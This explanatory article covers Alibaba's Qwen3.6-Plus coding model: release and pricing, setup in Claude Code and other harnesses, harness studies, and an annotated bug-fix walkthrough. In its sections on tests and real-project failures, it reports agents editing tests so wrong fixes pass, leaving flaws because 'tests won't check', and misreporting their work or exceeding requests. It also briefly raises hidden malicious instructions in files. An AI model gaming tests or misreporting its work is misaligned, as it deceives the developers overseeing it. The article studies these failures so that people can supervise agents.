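# Agentic Coding and Visual Coding with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus

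## What Qwen3.6-Plus is and what Alibaba announced

Qwen3.6-Plus is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released on 2 April 2026. It belongs to the Qwen family of models, which Alibaba offers through its cloud business. The model takes in text, images and video and produces text, including code. Alibaba presented it mainly as a tool for software developers, particularly for agentic coding and visual coding. In agentic coding, the model itself plans a change to a program, edits the files, runs the tests and revises. In visual coding, it writes or changes code based on an image, such as a screenshot of a web page.

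Alibaba has brought out several newer models since then, but in December 2026 it still sold access to this one.

### The basic terms

A small bug shows what most of the vocabulary refers to. Suppose an online shop gives a customer a voucher worth 10 euros, and the final bill comes out 10 euros too low. The relevant code sits in two files:

```python
# cart.py
def cart_total(items, voucher):
    return sum(item.price for item in items) - voucher

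# checkout.py
def amount_due(items, voucher):
    return cart_total(items, voucher) - voucher
```

Both functions subtract the voucher, but each looks reasonable alone, so a person who pastes only `checkout.py` into a chatbot may well get a plausible answer that misses the mistake. Developers keep a project's files together in a repository, and a task that requires finding and changing code across those files is called a repository-level task. This example is tiny, but real tasks can involve hundreds of files.

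A language model cannot open any of these files by itself. It receives and returns text in units called tokens, each often a word or part of a word. The two functions above come to well under a hundred tokens. A program around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, passes on results and controls when it stops. Claude Code, from the American company Anthropic, and Cline are examples. In the voucher case, the model might request a search for the word "voucher". The harness runs the search and returns the matches. The model then requests an edit to `checkout.py`, and the harness applies it and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the harness sends the error message back to the model, which tries again. A model that works in a loop like this, choosing actions and reading the results, is called an agent.

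Everything the model needs at a given step has to fit into its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness normally sends the record of the job so far each time: the request, the files, the edits and the test output. That record grows quickly, which is why announcements of coding models emphasize the size of the window.

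### Release and access

On 30 March 2026, three days before the launch, a free preview of the model appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. The preview's page, OpenRouter's *Qwen* (2026), carried a warning that the model collected prompts and replies for possible use in improving it. For programmers, that could mean giving away the source code in their prompts. The page also listed one day's traffic as 8.88 billion input tokens and about 70 million completion tokens, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Agents produce this imbalance because they reread so much text, but people asking short questions about long documents would too.

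The official release followed on 2 April. Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* (2026) lists the model under 1 April, but the dated version in the same entry is `qwen3.6-plus-2026-04-02`, and both the press release and the news coverage give 2 April.

Qwen3.6-Plus runs only on Alibaba's servers. The company did not publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run it independently. People can use the model in a browser through Qwen Chat, and developers can call it through Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's platform for building AI applications. OpenRouter also offers the model, but it forwards every request to Alibaba Cloud, its only provider for Qwen3.6-Plus. A team whose rules forbid sending source code to an outside company therefore cannot use Qwen3.6-Plus on its code.

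Alibaba Cloud's model page, *qwen3.6-plus*, lists a context window of 1,000,000 tokens and a maximum reply length of 65,536 tokens. Prices in the Beijing region start at 2 yuan per million input tokens and 12 yuan per million output tokens, with higher rates for very long inputs. Alibaba offers the model in Beijing, Singapore, Frankfurt, Virginia, Tokyo and Hong Kong. It marks the last four as "Global", so choosing Frankfurt may not guarantee that the computation stays in Germany, and a company with rules about data location should ask Alibaba.

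Alibaba also promised smaller Qwen3.6 models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, and it released two that month. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B came out on 16 April. It has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, and it was the first open-weight model of the series, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba open-sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to rival larger AI models in coding* (2026). Alibaba Cloud compared it with its predecessor of the same size and with small open models such as Gemma4-31B. Qwen3.6-27B followed on 22 April. Despite the similar names, both are separate models from Qwen3.6-Plus, so tests of them don't measure its performance.

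### What Alibaba claimed

Alibaba announced Qwen3.6-Plus in a press release, which Alibaba Cloud (2026) issued on 2 April, and in a longer technical post by the Qwen team, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Plus*. The post includes benchmark results, notes on the test settings and setup instructions. The two documents overlap a good deal, but their wording differs in places that matter to a prospective user.

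| Subject | Press release | Technical post |
|---|---|---|
| "Capability loop" | Covers the whole product: perceiving, reasoning and acting in one workflow | Comes under the heading "Visual Agents", as a goal for work with images and video |
| Coding | The model "autonomously plans, tests, and iterates on code" and delivers "production-ready solutions" | "A new state-of-the-art standard", from frontend development to repository-level problems |
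| Images as a source for code | Interface screenshots, hand-drawn wireframes, product prototypes | Interface screenshots, product prototypes, design mockups |
| How it gets from image to code | "Instantly" | By "gradually closing the loop" between understanding, generating and modifying |
| Context window | 1 million tokens by default | 1 million tokens by default |
| Compatible coding tools | OpenClaw, Claude Code, Cline | The same three, and Qwen Code, Kilo Code and OpenCode |

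In its technical post, the Qwen team describes the "capability loop" as four stages (perception, understanding, reasoning and task execution). The team says it wants to equip the model with this loop and is "moving step by step" towards it. Alibaba Cloud makes a stronger claim in the press release, where it says that it optimized the model for the loop. Alizila, Alibaba's news site, puts the loop "at the core of this evolution" in an article that Alibaba Cloud republished. The loop isn't a component of the model, and none of these documents describes a mechanism for it. Any model that can read images and call tools would fit the definition once it had a harness, so the phrase doesn't distinguish Qwen3.6-Plus from its competitors.

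The discrepancy over wireframes matters more in practice. A wireframe outlines a page with boxes where the text, pictures and buttons will go. A hand-drawn one leaves the model to choose nearly all of the colours, fonts and spacing, which a screenshot or mockup (a finished-looking picture of the design) would specify. Alibaba mentions hand-drawn wireframes in the press release and the Alizila article, but the Qwen team's list omits them. The model may still handle them, but a designer who wants to work from sketches has only promotional text from the launch to rely on, so it makes sense to test a few before planning around the feature.

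Alibaba's statements about how Qwen3.6-Plus ranks do not quite agree with one another. The Qwen team's technical post claims a new state of the art in coding, but later says the model "closely matches industry leaders" on the mainstream benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) for code repair. The second claim is weaker and probably the better guide. Alibaba also called the model "China's most capable model for programming", a phrase that appears in CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, targeting agentic coding* (2026). All three claims date from April 2026.

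Outside coverage on the day was measured. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was trying to regain momentum in the AI race, and attributes the claims about writing, testing and troubleshooting code to Alibaba. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus, its third proprietary AI model in days* qualifies the benchmark results, noting that the model only partly beat Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had already replaced with a stronger version, and that Alibaba had run some of the measurements itself.

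"Production-ready" also deserves some suspicion. Alibaba does not define it in either document. It would ordinarily mean code that a company can release to customers without further work, which is a much higher standard than passing the tests in a repository. The voucher bug could remain in a project that passes all its tests if nobody had written a test for vouchers.

### What is known about the design

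Alibaba disclosed little about how it built Qwen3.6-Plus. The Qwen team's technical post does not describe the architecture or training data and gives no parameter count.

OpenRouter's page for the model gives the most specific public description of its architecture, which it calls a hybrid of linear attention and sparse mixture-of-experts. Attention relates each token to the others in the text. Linear attention does this through a compact running summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs. A sparse mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of the parameters are not used for any given token.

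That description is probably right, though the evidence is indirect. In its release log, Alibaba Cloud attributes this same hybrid design to Qwen3.5-Plus, the direct predecessor, and to the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Qwen3.6-Plus was released between them, but its entry covers only what the model can do. Alibaba seems unlikely to have dropped the design for one model and returned to it two weeks later.

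Much more is public about the predecessor. In Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the Qwen team introduced an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion, or about 4 percent, are active at once. The Decoder considered that ratio of total to active parameters unusually high. The model uses a type of linear attention called Gated Delta Networks, and Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* adds that it has roughly three layers of this for every layer of full attention. Its hosted version was Qwen3.5-Plus.

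Nothing Alibaba has published justifies applying these numbers to Qwen3.6-Plus. Third-party websites give conflicting parameter counts for it, including 72 billion and 309 billion. Alibaba has confirmed neither, so the model's size is best treated as unknown. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of a later Qwen model as undisclosed too.

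Alibaba also does not appear to have published a system card for Qwen3.6-Plus. In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour and what it found. The technical post has no safety section. This might be a minor gap for a chatbot, but a coding agent runs commands on a user's computer and reads files that strangers may have written. A buyer would want to know how often the model deletes something it shouldn't, or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a downloaded file. Alibaba may have tested for both, but without published results, users have to find out for themselves.

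### Earlier and later models

Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus less than seven weeks after Qwen3.5-Plus, which came out on 15 February 2026. On 20 April it released a preview of Qwen3.6-Max, a larger model in the same series, which Alibaba Cloud described as better than Qwen3.6-Plus at agentic coding and frontend work. By the company's account, Qwen3.6-Plus was therefore its strongest coding model for less than three weeks. But the preview accepted only text, so it could not turn screenshots into code.

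Qwen3.7-Max followed on 21 May, initially also for text only. Qwen3.7-Plus, the direct successor to Qwen3.6-Plus, came on 1 June. It accepts images and generates code from them, and Alibaba likewise positioned it as the economical choice in its series. Qwen3.8-Max arrived at the start of August with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). Alibaba published an open-weight version about ten days later, so a far newer Qwen model can be downloaded while Qwen3.6-Plus cannot.

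The newest flagship is Qwen4-Max, a closed-weights model. Alibaba made it generally available on 16 November after a limited preview that began on 11 November (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). Alibaba said that it outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle (*Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026).

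Alibaba Cloud's *Models* (2026), a guide last updated on 24 April, calls Qwen3.6-Plus "ideal for large codebases". The recommendation covered the models on sale in April, before any Qwen3.7, Qwen3.8 or Qwen4 models existed, so it may be outdated.

The model was still in service on 3 December 2026, when Alibaba Cloud listed it with prices and full usage limits and stated that the plain name `qwen3.6-plus` was functionally equivalent to the 2 April version. A developer who calls it today should therefore get the model that reviewers tested in the spring, which makes those test results more useful.

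It is uncertain how long this will last. Under its *Model decommissioning policy*, Alibaba Cloud gives at least three months' notice before shutting down a stable model, and it closes a retiring model to new users as soon as it gives notice. The next batch of retirements is on 19 January 2027, and the details are in separate announcements. The Qwen3.6-Plus page showed no retirement notice in early December, but anyone starting a long project should check those announcements first.

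## Connecting the model to Claude Code, Cline and other coding tools

Claude Code is Anthropic's product, but it can use Qwen3.6-Plus because the tool and the model are separate programs that communicate over the internet. Claude Code sends every request in a fixed format, and any server that accepts and replies in that format can replace Anthropic's. Most coding tools use either OpenAI's format or Anthropic's. Alibaba Cloud accepts both for Qwen3.6-Plus, so users can connect a tool by changing a few settings.

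### One request, there and back

Suppose a programmer opens the online shop's code in Claude Code and reports that bills with a voucher come out 10 euros too low. Claude Code takes the server address from its settings, adds `/v1/messages` and sends a request there. The request contains the programmer's key, the model name `qwen3.6-plus`, the conversation so far and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes.

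To search for the word "voucher", the model replies with a structured block that names a tool. Simplified, it might look like this:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_1", "name": "Grep",
 "input": {"pattern": "voucher"}}
```

Claude Code runs the search on the programmer's computer. It then sends a second request, which repeats the conversation and adds the result under the same ID:

```json
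{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "call_1",
 "content": "cart.py: 2 lines, checkout.py: 2 lines"}
```

Each later step, such as an edit or a test run, uses the same pair of messages. The loop ends when the model replies with text and no tool call. Claude Code makes all the edits and runs all the commands on the programmer's computer, under its own permission rules.

The current reference for Alibaba's version of the Anthropic format is Alibaba Cloud's *Anthropic-compatible Messages*, which still listed Qwen3.6-Plus at the start of December 2026. One difference from the original format is that Alibaba offers no way to fetch a list of models, so a tool that requests one gets a "not found" error. This is harmless in Claude Code, where the user enters the model names by hand.

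Failed commands are a bigger concern. In Anthropic's format, a harness can mark a failed tool result with an `is_error` flag. Qwen Cloud's *Anthropic compatible*, a May 2026 guide from Alibaba's developer platform for Qwen models, lists that flag as unsupported, and the newer reference doesn't list it among a tool result's fields. The model probably has to recognize a failure from the text alone, which is easy when a test prints an error but much harder when a command fails without printing anything.

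### Setting up Claude Code

Alibaba sells access in three main ways. Pay-as-you-go charges by the token, the Coding Plan has a fixed monthly fee and a quota of requests, and the Token Plan is a subscription that deducts credits according to tokens used. Each has its own keys and server address, and most setup errors come from mixing them.

At launch, Alibaba listed four settings for Claude Code: the base address, the key, the main model and a "small fast model" for minor background jobs. Current instructions replace the last one with a Haiku setting and add Sonnet and Opus settings, named after Anthropic's three sizes of model. There is also one for subagents, helpers that take over part of a job. Qwen Cloud's *Claude Code* puts Qwen3.6-Plus in every position. The settings go in the file `~/.claude/settings.json`, starting with the address, the key and the main model:

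```json
{
  "env": {
    "ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL": "<address for your plan and region>",
    "ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN": "<key from the same plan>",
    "ANTHROPIC_MODEL": "qwen3.6-plus"
  }
}
```

The other positions each need a line of the same form inside `env`. Their names are `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_HAIKU_MODEL`, `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_SONNET_MODEL`, `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_OPUS_MODEL` and `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL`.

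The error messages below come mostly from Alibaba Cloud's *Claude Code*, the company's own guide.

| Setting | What it does | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base address | Sends requests to Alibaba instead of Anthropic | If it is missing, Claude Code reports "Unable to connect to Anthropic services". It must end in `/apps/anthropic`, with no extra `/v1` |
| Key | Identifies the account and the plan | A key from a different plan produces error 401, "invalid_api_key" |
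| Main model | Does the coding work | A misspelled name produces a "not supported" error, and a model close to retirement can produce error 403 |
| Haiku model (formerly small fast model) | Handles minor background jobs | If it is empty, Claude Code requests an Anthropic model and the request fails |
| Sonnet, Opus and subagent models | Handle work that Claude Code assigns to those positions | The same |

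If a position is left empty, the main conversation may work normally while other requests fail, so Qwen Cloud tells users to fill every position. The positions can hold different models. Alibaba's pay-as-you-go example uses the lighter Qwen3.6-Flash in the Haiku position.

If a Coding Plan subscriber enters the general key and the general address by mistake, the connection works without an error, but Alibaba bills every request on top of the subscription.

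By default, Claude Code assumes a context window of 200,000 tokens, a fifth of what Qwen3.6-Plus accepts. Users who want the full window have to set `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_CONTEXT_TOKENS` to 1000000.

The other default is the permission mode, which recent versions of Claude Code set to "auto" for interactive sessions. In this mode, a classifier decides whether a command can run without the user's approval. The classifier uses the model in the Sonnet position, so with the settings above Qwen3.6-Plus would check its own commands. Alibaba has published nothing on how well it does this, but warns that on the Token Plan the check sometimes returns no usable answer. Claude Code then does not run the command, which is safer than running it unchecked but can stall a job. Users who would rather decide for themselves can switch to the `default` mode, which requires approval for every operation.

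Alibaba suggests testing the setup with `claude -p "Hello"`. A reply confirms that the address, the key and the main model work, but it doesn't test tool use. Asking the model to read a file and run the project's tests would check that too.

### Cline, Qwen Code and OpenClaw

Cline is an extension for the code editor VS Code. Like Claude Code, it needs an address, a matching key and the model name. Alibaba Cloud's *Coding plan overview* lists Cline as a supported tool and gives one address for each format. The OpenAI-format address ends in `/v1` and the Anthropic-format one in `/apps/anthropic`, so the address has to match the format selected in the tool.

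Qwen Code is the Qwen team's own open-source agent for the terminal. At launch, Alibaba promised 1,000 free Qwen3.6-Plus calls a day to every user who signed in with a Qwen account. According to the project's news log, the quota fell to 100 calls a day on 13 April 2026 and the free tier ended on 15 April, less than two weeks after the model's release. Some documentation is out of date, including an Alibaba Cloud setup page that still lists the 1,000 free calls. Users now need a Coding Plan, an account with a service such as OpenRouter or their own API key, which they enter after running `qwen auth`.

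OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. It connects through the OpenAI format and reads the key from the `QWEN_API_KEY` variable. OpenClaw's *Qwen / Model Studio* recommends pay-as-you-go for Qwen3.6-Plus because the Coding Plan can lag behind Alibaba's main catalogue. This advice now looks outdated, since the Coding Plan includes the model. The sample configuration in Alibaba's launch instructions for OpenClaw uses the Coding Plan address, so an ordinary pay-as-you-go key will not work with it.

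The Coding Plan costs 200 yuan a month and allows up to 6,000 requests in five hours and 90,000 in a month. Every step of an agent's loop counts as a request, and Alibaba estimates that a complex task takes 10 to 30 requests or more. The plan is for interactive use only. A company that wants an agent to run overnight from a script has to use another plan, or Alibaba may suspend the subscription.

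### What happens to the code that users send

A coding agent sends large parts of a project to Alibaba, and whether the company is allowed to reuse them depends on the plan. The free preview on OpenRouter came with a warning about this reuse.

For the paid service, Alibaba Cloud says in its FAQ that it "will never use your data for model training". Qwen Cloud says it processes inputs and outputs in memory and does not keep them in permanent storage after replying, except when a request uses OpenAI's newer Responses format. In that case, it stores the conversation so that later requests can build on it. Claude Code uses the Anthropic format, so this exception does not affect it.

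But subscribers to the Coding Plan, a paid product for programmers, authorize Alibaba to use their inputs and the model's output to improve the service and its models. They can withdraw that permission only by giving up the plan, and the withdrawal does not cover data they have already sent. The FAQ's "never" is therefore too broad, and subscribers should go by the plan's own terms. Alibaba Cloud makes the same distinction in a comparison of its plans, where it promises not to train on data from the Token Plan's Team Edition.

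The key and address in a settings file determine which terms apply, so two colleagues can use the same model in the same tool while only one gives Alibaba permission to learn from the code. A team with confidential code should check that nobody's base address contains the word `coding`, which marks the Coding Plan. These terms are all contractual promises that a customer has no practical way to verify.

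### How much the harness matters

When Alibaba calls a tool compatible, it means the tool and the model can exchange requests. The model may still do better in one tool than in another, because their harnesses differ in how much earlier work they pass to the model and how they report errors. Several research groups have measured this effect by running the same model in different harnesses.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness, using a compressed four-bit version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the small open-weight relative of Qwen3.6-Plus. The plain configuration gave the model the whole conversation and stopped when the context window was full. The other shortened older tool results once the prompt reached half the window, and intervened when the model kept repeating a failing command. Lewis ran both on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified,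 a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects that checks fixes by running tests.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved, plain configuration | Solved, managed configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The managed configuration solved two thirds more tasks with the smallest window but had no advantage with the largest. The pattern was the same on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, where the managed configuration solved 72 of 316 tasks with a small window, against 31 for the plain one, and 99 against 101 with a large window. The managed configuration also did more work, because it kept going after the plain one had run out of space. Lewis ran each task once per configuration and tested the changes only together, so the effect of shortening old results can't be separated from that of interrupting repetition.

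The tight-window result probably has little bearing on ordinary use of Qwen3.6-Plus. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-Plus itself on SWE-bench Pro tasks in two harnesses. Dividing their token counts by the number of steps gives an average prompt of about 27,000 tokens in one harness and 40,000 in the other. Prompts grow during a run, so the last ones would be larger, but most should still fit within Claude Code's default window of 200,000 tokens. Lewis's result for the widest window is therefore the better guide for bug fixes of this size. Longer jobs could fill the window, and then the handling of old results might matter again.

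Hu and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on how the harness changes this model's behaviour. They compared mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which the model works through the command line, with OpenCode, a full product with specialized tools. The averages for Qwen3.6-Plus per task were:

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 58 | 38 |
| Tool calls | 56 | 61 |
| Input tokens | 1.57 million | 1.50 million |
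| Output tokens | 66,800 | 11,100 |

The model wrote six times as much text in the minimal harness, which affects the bill because output tokens cost more than input tokens. The difference in results was much smaller. Across five Qwen models, OpenCode's lead on a sample of 300 tasks shrank from 6 percentage points with the weakest, Qwen3-Max, to 2.67 with the strongest, Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen3.6-Plus ranks between them, so its gap was probably also a few points. A gap of 2.67 points is only eight tasks, which could easily be chance. The team also switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the token counts could be quite different with it on.

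On more open-ended work, Qwen3.6-Plus did not reliably do better in the fuller harness. In ProgramBench, where the model has to rebuild a whole program from scratch, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max, consistently did better in OpenCode. On the full benchmark, Qwen3.7-Max did best in Claude Code, a competitor's tool and one of four harnesses tested, scoring 52.3 against 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent. This is encouraging for people who want to run Qwen models in Claude Code, though Qwen3.6-Plus may be too weak to get the same benefit.

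Gaps between harnesses can be much larger. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested seven harnesses on 300 office and software tasks, each scored by automatic checks of the finished files. On the 274 tasks given to all ten models, the best and worst harnesses were 5 to 9.5 points apart for nine models. The tenth, a small open-weight model called Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode, 61.7 in Claude Code, 58.3 in OpenClaw and 25.9 in Goose.

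Part of the gap arose because Qwen3.8-27B kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose does not have, while other models used the command line instead. Yao and colleagues found such calls on only 33 of the 261 tasks they inspected, so these calls cannot explain the whole gap. In other runs the model worked out what to do but never wrote the files.

These numbers don't predict how Qwen3.6-Plus will perform, because it is a different and presumably much larger model. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses, so a gap of 39 points seems unlikely. The mismatch between model and harness is a more plausible risk, because models from one family may call tools in similar ways. Repeated calls to a tool that does not exist are easy to spot in a log and are a good reason to try another harness. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so differences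 of two or three points between harnesses mean little.

Alibaba describes its own coding tool, Qwen Code, as deeply optimized for its models. Evidence from other companies is mixed on whether a model works best in its developer's own tool, or harness. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two benchmarks but not on a third, and that OpenAI's Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. They did not test a Qwen model. They also found that the ranking of models depends on the harness. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude solved 36 and GPT 31 in a harness called OpenHands, but in another, PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT 38. Some of the failures occurred because PI sets no time limit on commands by default, which left 34 runs hanging on a final command that never finished.

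None of these four studies tested Qwen3.6-Plus in Claude Code, Cline, Qwen Code or OpenClaw, so there is no good evidence that it gets better results in one than in another. A team can compare two of these tools by having the model fix about ten of the team's past bugs in each, with the same tests and time limit, and then reading the logs of the failed runs.

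## Taking a repository task from first draft to tested code

In its launch press release, Alibaba Cloud said Qwen3.6-Plus manages a coding job "from objective breakdown to final refinement". The model repeatedly edits the code and tests it, and the outcome depends heavily on how good the tests are. A bad fix can pass them, so a person still has to supervise.

### A bug fix, step by step

The voucher bug can serve as an example, though what follows is not a recorded run of Qwen3.6-Plus. A customer with a 50-euro basket and a 10-euro voucher should pay 40 euros. The shop charges 30 because `cart_total` and `amount_due` both subtract the voucher. The shop's cart page displays the result of `cart_total`, and an older test checks that this page shows 40 euros.

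Before changing anything, a careful agent writes a test that reproduces the fault:

```python
def test_voucher_counts_once():
    items = [Item(price=50)]
    assert amount_due(items, voucher=10) == 40
```

| Step | What the model sees | What it decides | What the harness does | What a supervisor should check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break down the objective | The bug report and the list of tools | To find the subtraction, reproduce the fault, fix it and run the tests | Sends the request and the tool list | Does the request state the correct amount and what must stay the same? |
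| Search | Matches for "voucher", then both files | That the code subtracts the voucher twice | Runs the search and returns the text | Did the model look up what else calls `cart_total`? |
| Reproduce | `assert 30 == 40` | That the new test captures the fault | Saves the test and runs it | Does the test fail because of the voucher, or because of a typing error? |
| Draft | Both functions and the failing test | To remove the subtraction in `cart.py` | Applies the edit | Does the edit stay within the request? |
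| Run the tests | The new test passes and the older one fails | To look into the older test | Runs the tests and returns the output | Did all the tests run, or only the new one? |
| Read the failure | The cart page shows 50 euros instead of 40 | That the page needs the discounted amount | Returns the page's code | Does this explanation fit the code? |
| Revise | The failure and the page's code | To restore `cart.py` and remove the subtraction in `checkout.py` | Applies both edits and reruns the tests | Did the model change the older test? |
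| Stop | All tests pass | To write a summary and request no more tools | Ends the loop | Does the summary match the edits and the test output? |

The first draft is a reasonable guess, since the name `cart_total` suggests a plain sum of prices. It even passes the new test. Only the older test reveals that the cart page depends on the discount. The final fix changes one line:

```python
# checkout.py
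def amount_due(items, voucher):
    return cart_total(items, voucher)
```

Real jobs take longer. In Hu and colleagues' runs, Qwen3.6-Plus typically needed dozens of steps.

### Why tests help and where they mislead

Until a model runs the code, it can only predict what its fix will do, and such predictions are often wrong. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 runs in which four open-weight models each worked on the same 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks in mini-SWE-agent. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Another language model extracted 76,537 checkable statements from their reasoning and compared them with the repository and the documentation.

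The team estimated that at least 9.6 percent of the statements were false. The checker rejected 5.5 percent of statements about the task's requirements, but 13.5 percent of those about existing code and 14.7 percent of those about how a fix would work. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only about one error in nine concerned a wrong or nonexistent function, file or field. More often, the model named the right one but described its behavior incorrectly, so a reviewer who only confirms that a function exists will miss most of these errors.

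A false assumption does little harm if something exposes it in time. Of the 212 successful runs, 205 contained at least one false statement. In one case, Qwen3.8-27B's work relied on the false assumption that a software library treats versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, and the model corrected the error when its own check failed.

The other 188 runs failed, and in 127 of them the researchers traced a defect in the code to a false statement. For Qwen3.6-27B, the closest relative of Qwen3.6-Plus in the study, they did so in 32 of 56 failed runs. They then replayed the runs and, just before the model submitted its code, told it what it had got wrong. The model fixed the defect in 162 of 182 replays. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the false statements caused the defects. That seems a little strong, because a message that describes the correct behaviour might lead to the same fix whatever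 the cause. Users will also rarely have such a precise hint, which the researchers worked out from failed tests and a correct solution.

Weak tests are the most obvious way for a bad fix to get through. Only 34 of the 182 corrections led to more passing tests. In some of the others, the code had further defects, and in the rest no test covered the behaviour the model had just fixed. One task, in the forum software NodeBB, was to reserve certain tags for privileged users. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the tag check case-sensitive, having written "Probably exact" in its reasoning. But NodeBB converts tags to lower case before storing them, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`, and the tests did not cover this.

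In another run, the same model left a known flaw in its code because "tests won't check". Wang and colleagues suggest looking for such phrases in the reasoning. Qwen3.6-Plus users can do this if their coding tool displays the reasoning, which Alibaba's API returns in a separate field. Finding no such phrases proves little, though, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always fully explain how it reached its answer.

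Agents can also change the tests. In the voucher example, the model could have kept its first draft and edited the older test to expect 50 euros. Every test would then pass, but the cart page would show the wrong price. Banning all test edits would be too strict, since some requests do change what the program should do, but a supervisor should review every changed test and ask why it changed. Wang and colleagues did not count such edits separately, so their results don't indicate how common these edits are.

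Finally, code can pass for the wrong reason. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents arrived at passing code, using 2,614 runs on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the OpenHands harness. The eight models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, three Claude models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5) and four GPT models (4o, 4.1, 5.2-Codex and 5.3-Codex). For the 47 tasks with enough successful runs, the study merged several of those runs into a map of known routes to a solution. It then scored every run on how well it matched these routes and how orderly it was.

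Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7 percent) scored so low that the team called them "Lucky Passes":

| Type | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent kept trying until something passed |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | A partial fix passed because the tests had gaps |
| Unverified fix | 19 | The agent made a quick change and did not check it |
| Different approach | 15 | The agent found a valid solution by an unusual route |
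| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent read far more than it needed |

The label doesn't fit the 15 runs with a valid but unusual solution. Brute force and excessive exploration mainly waste time and money. The incomplete and unverified fixes, together about 5 percent of the passing runs, should worry a reviewer most. The total of 10.7 percent also depends on where the team set its cutoff.

The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 percent for GPT-4.1. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 had 18.7 percent, so a newer model doesn't necessarily work more carefully.

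### Failures in real projects

Benchmark tasks have no user who gives instructions along the way or reads the agent's reports. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers used Cursor, Claude Code and other tools on 1,639 repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done.

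| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% |

An episode can fall into more than one category. The percentages are shares of the episodes with an objection, so the 23 percent for agents misreporting their work doesn't apply to all sessions.

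In most of the misreports, an agent claimed too early that a feature worked or that its tests had passed, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. A supervisor should therefore rely on the test output in the harness's log rather than the model's summary of it. From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but misreports and violated instructions made up a growing share of the episodes.

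The request left out something important in 44 percent of the episodes where the agent misread what the developer wanted. In one case, a developer asked for pagination and got endless scrolling instead of numbered pages. The voucher request should therefore include the correct amount.

Tang and colleagues also report that 91.49 percent of visible resolutions came only after the developer had pushed back. This figure is less informative than it seems because the team counted a failure only if the developer had objected to it, so mistakes that agents noticed before anyone complained are usually missing from the data. Only 9.33 percent of the episodes had a visible resolution. The comparison between categories is more informative. Agents fixed about 20 percent of the visibly resolved command errors themselves, compared with 3 percent across all categories, probably because a failed command usually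 produces an error message straight away.

Most of the logs don't record which model the developer used. In those that do, Claude models wrote 94.9 percent of the responses. None of the three studies tested Qwen3.6-Plus, so their percentages may not apply to it. It probably has the same types of failure, though, since they appeared across several model families.

### How `preserve_thinking` works

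The voucher job started with a single request, but many sessions continue with follow-up messages. With Qwen3.6-Plus, Alibaba introduced the `preserve_thinking` API option, which controls how much of the model's earlier reasoning remains in context for those messages.

The option is off by default, so when the user sends a new message, the server drops all the reasoning the model wrote before it. The server keeps the reasoning the model writes between tool calls while working on the latest message. If the option is on, the server also keeps the reasoning from earlier messages. The model's visible replies, tool calls and tool results stay in the conversation either way.

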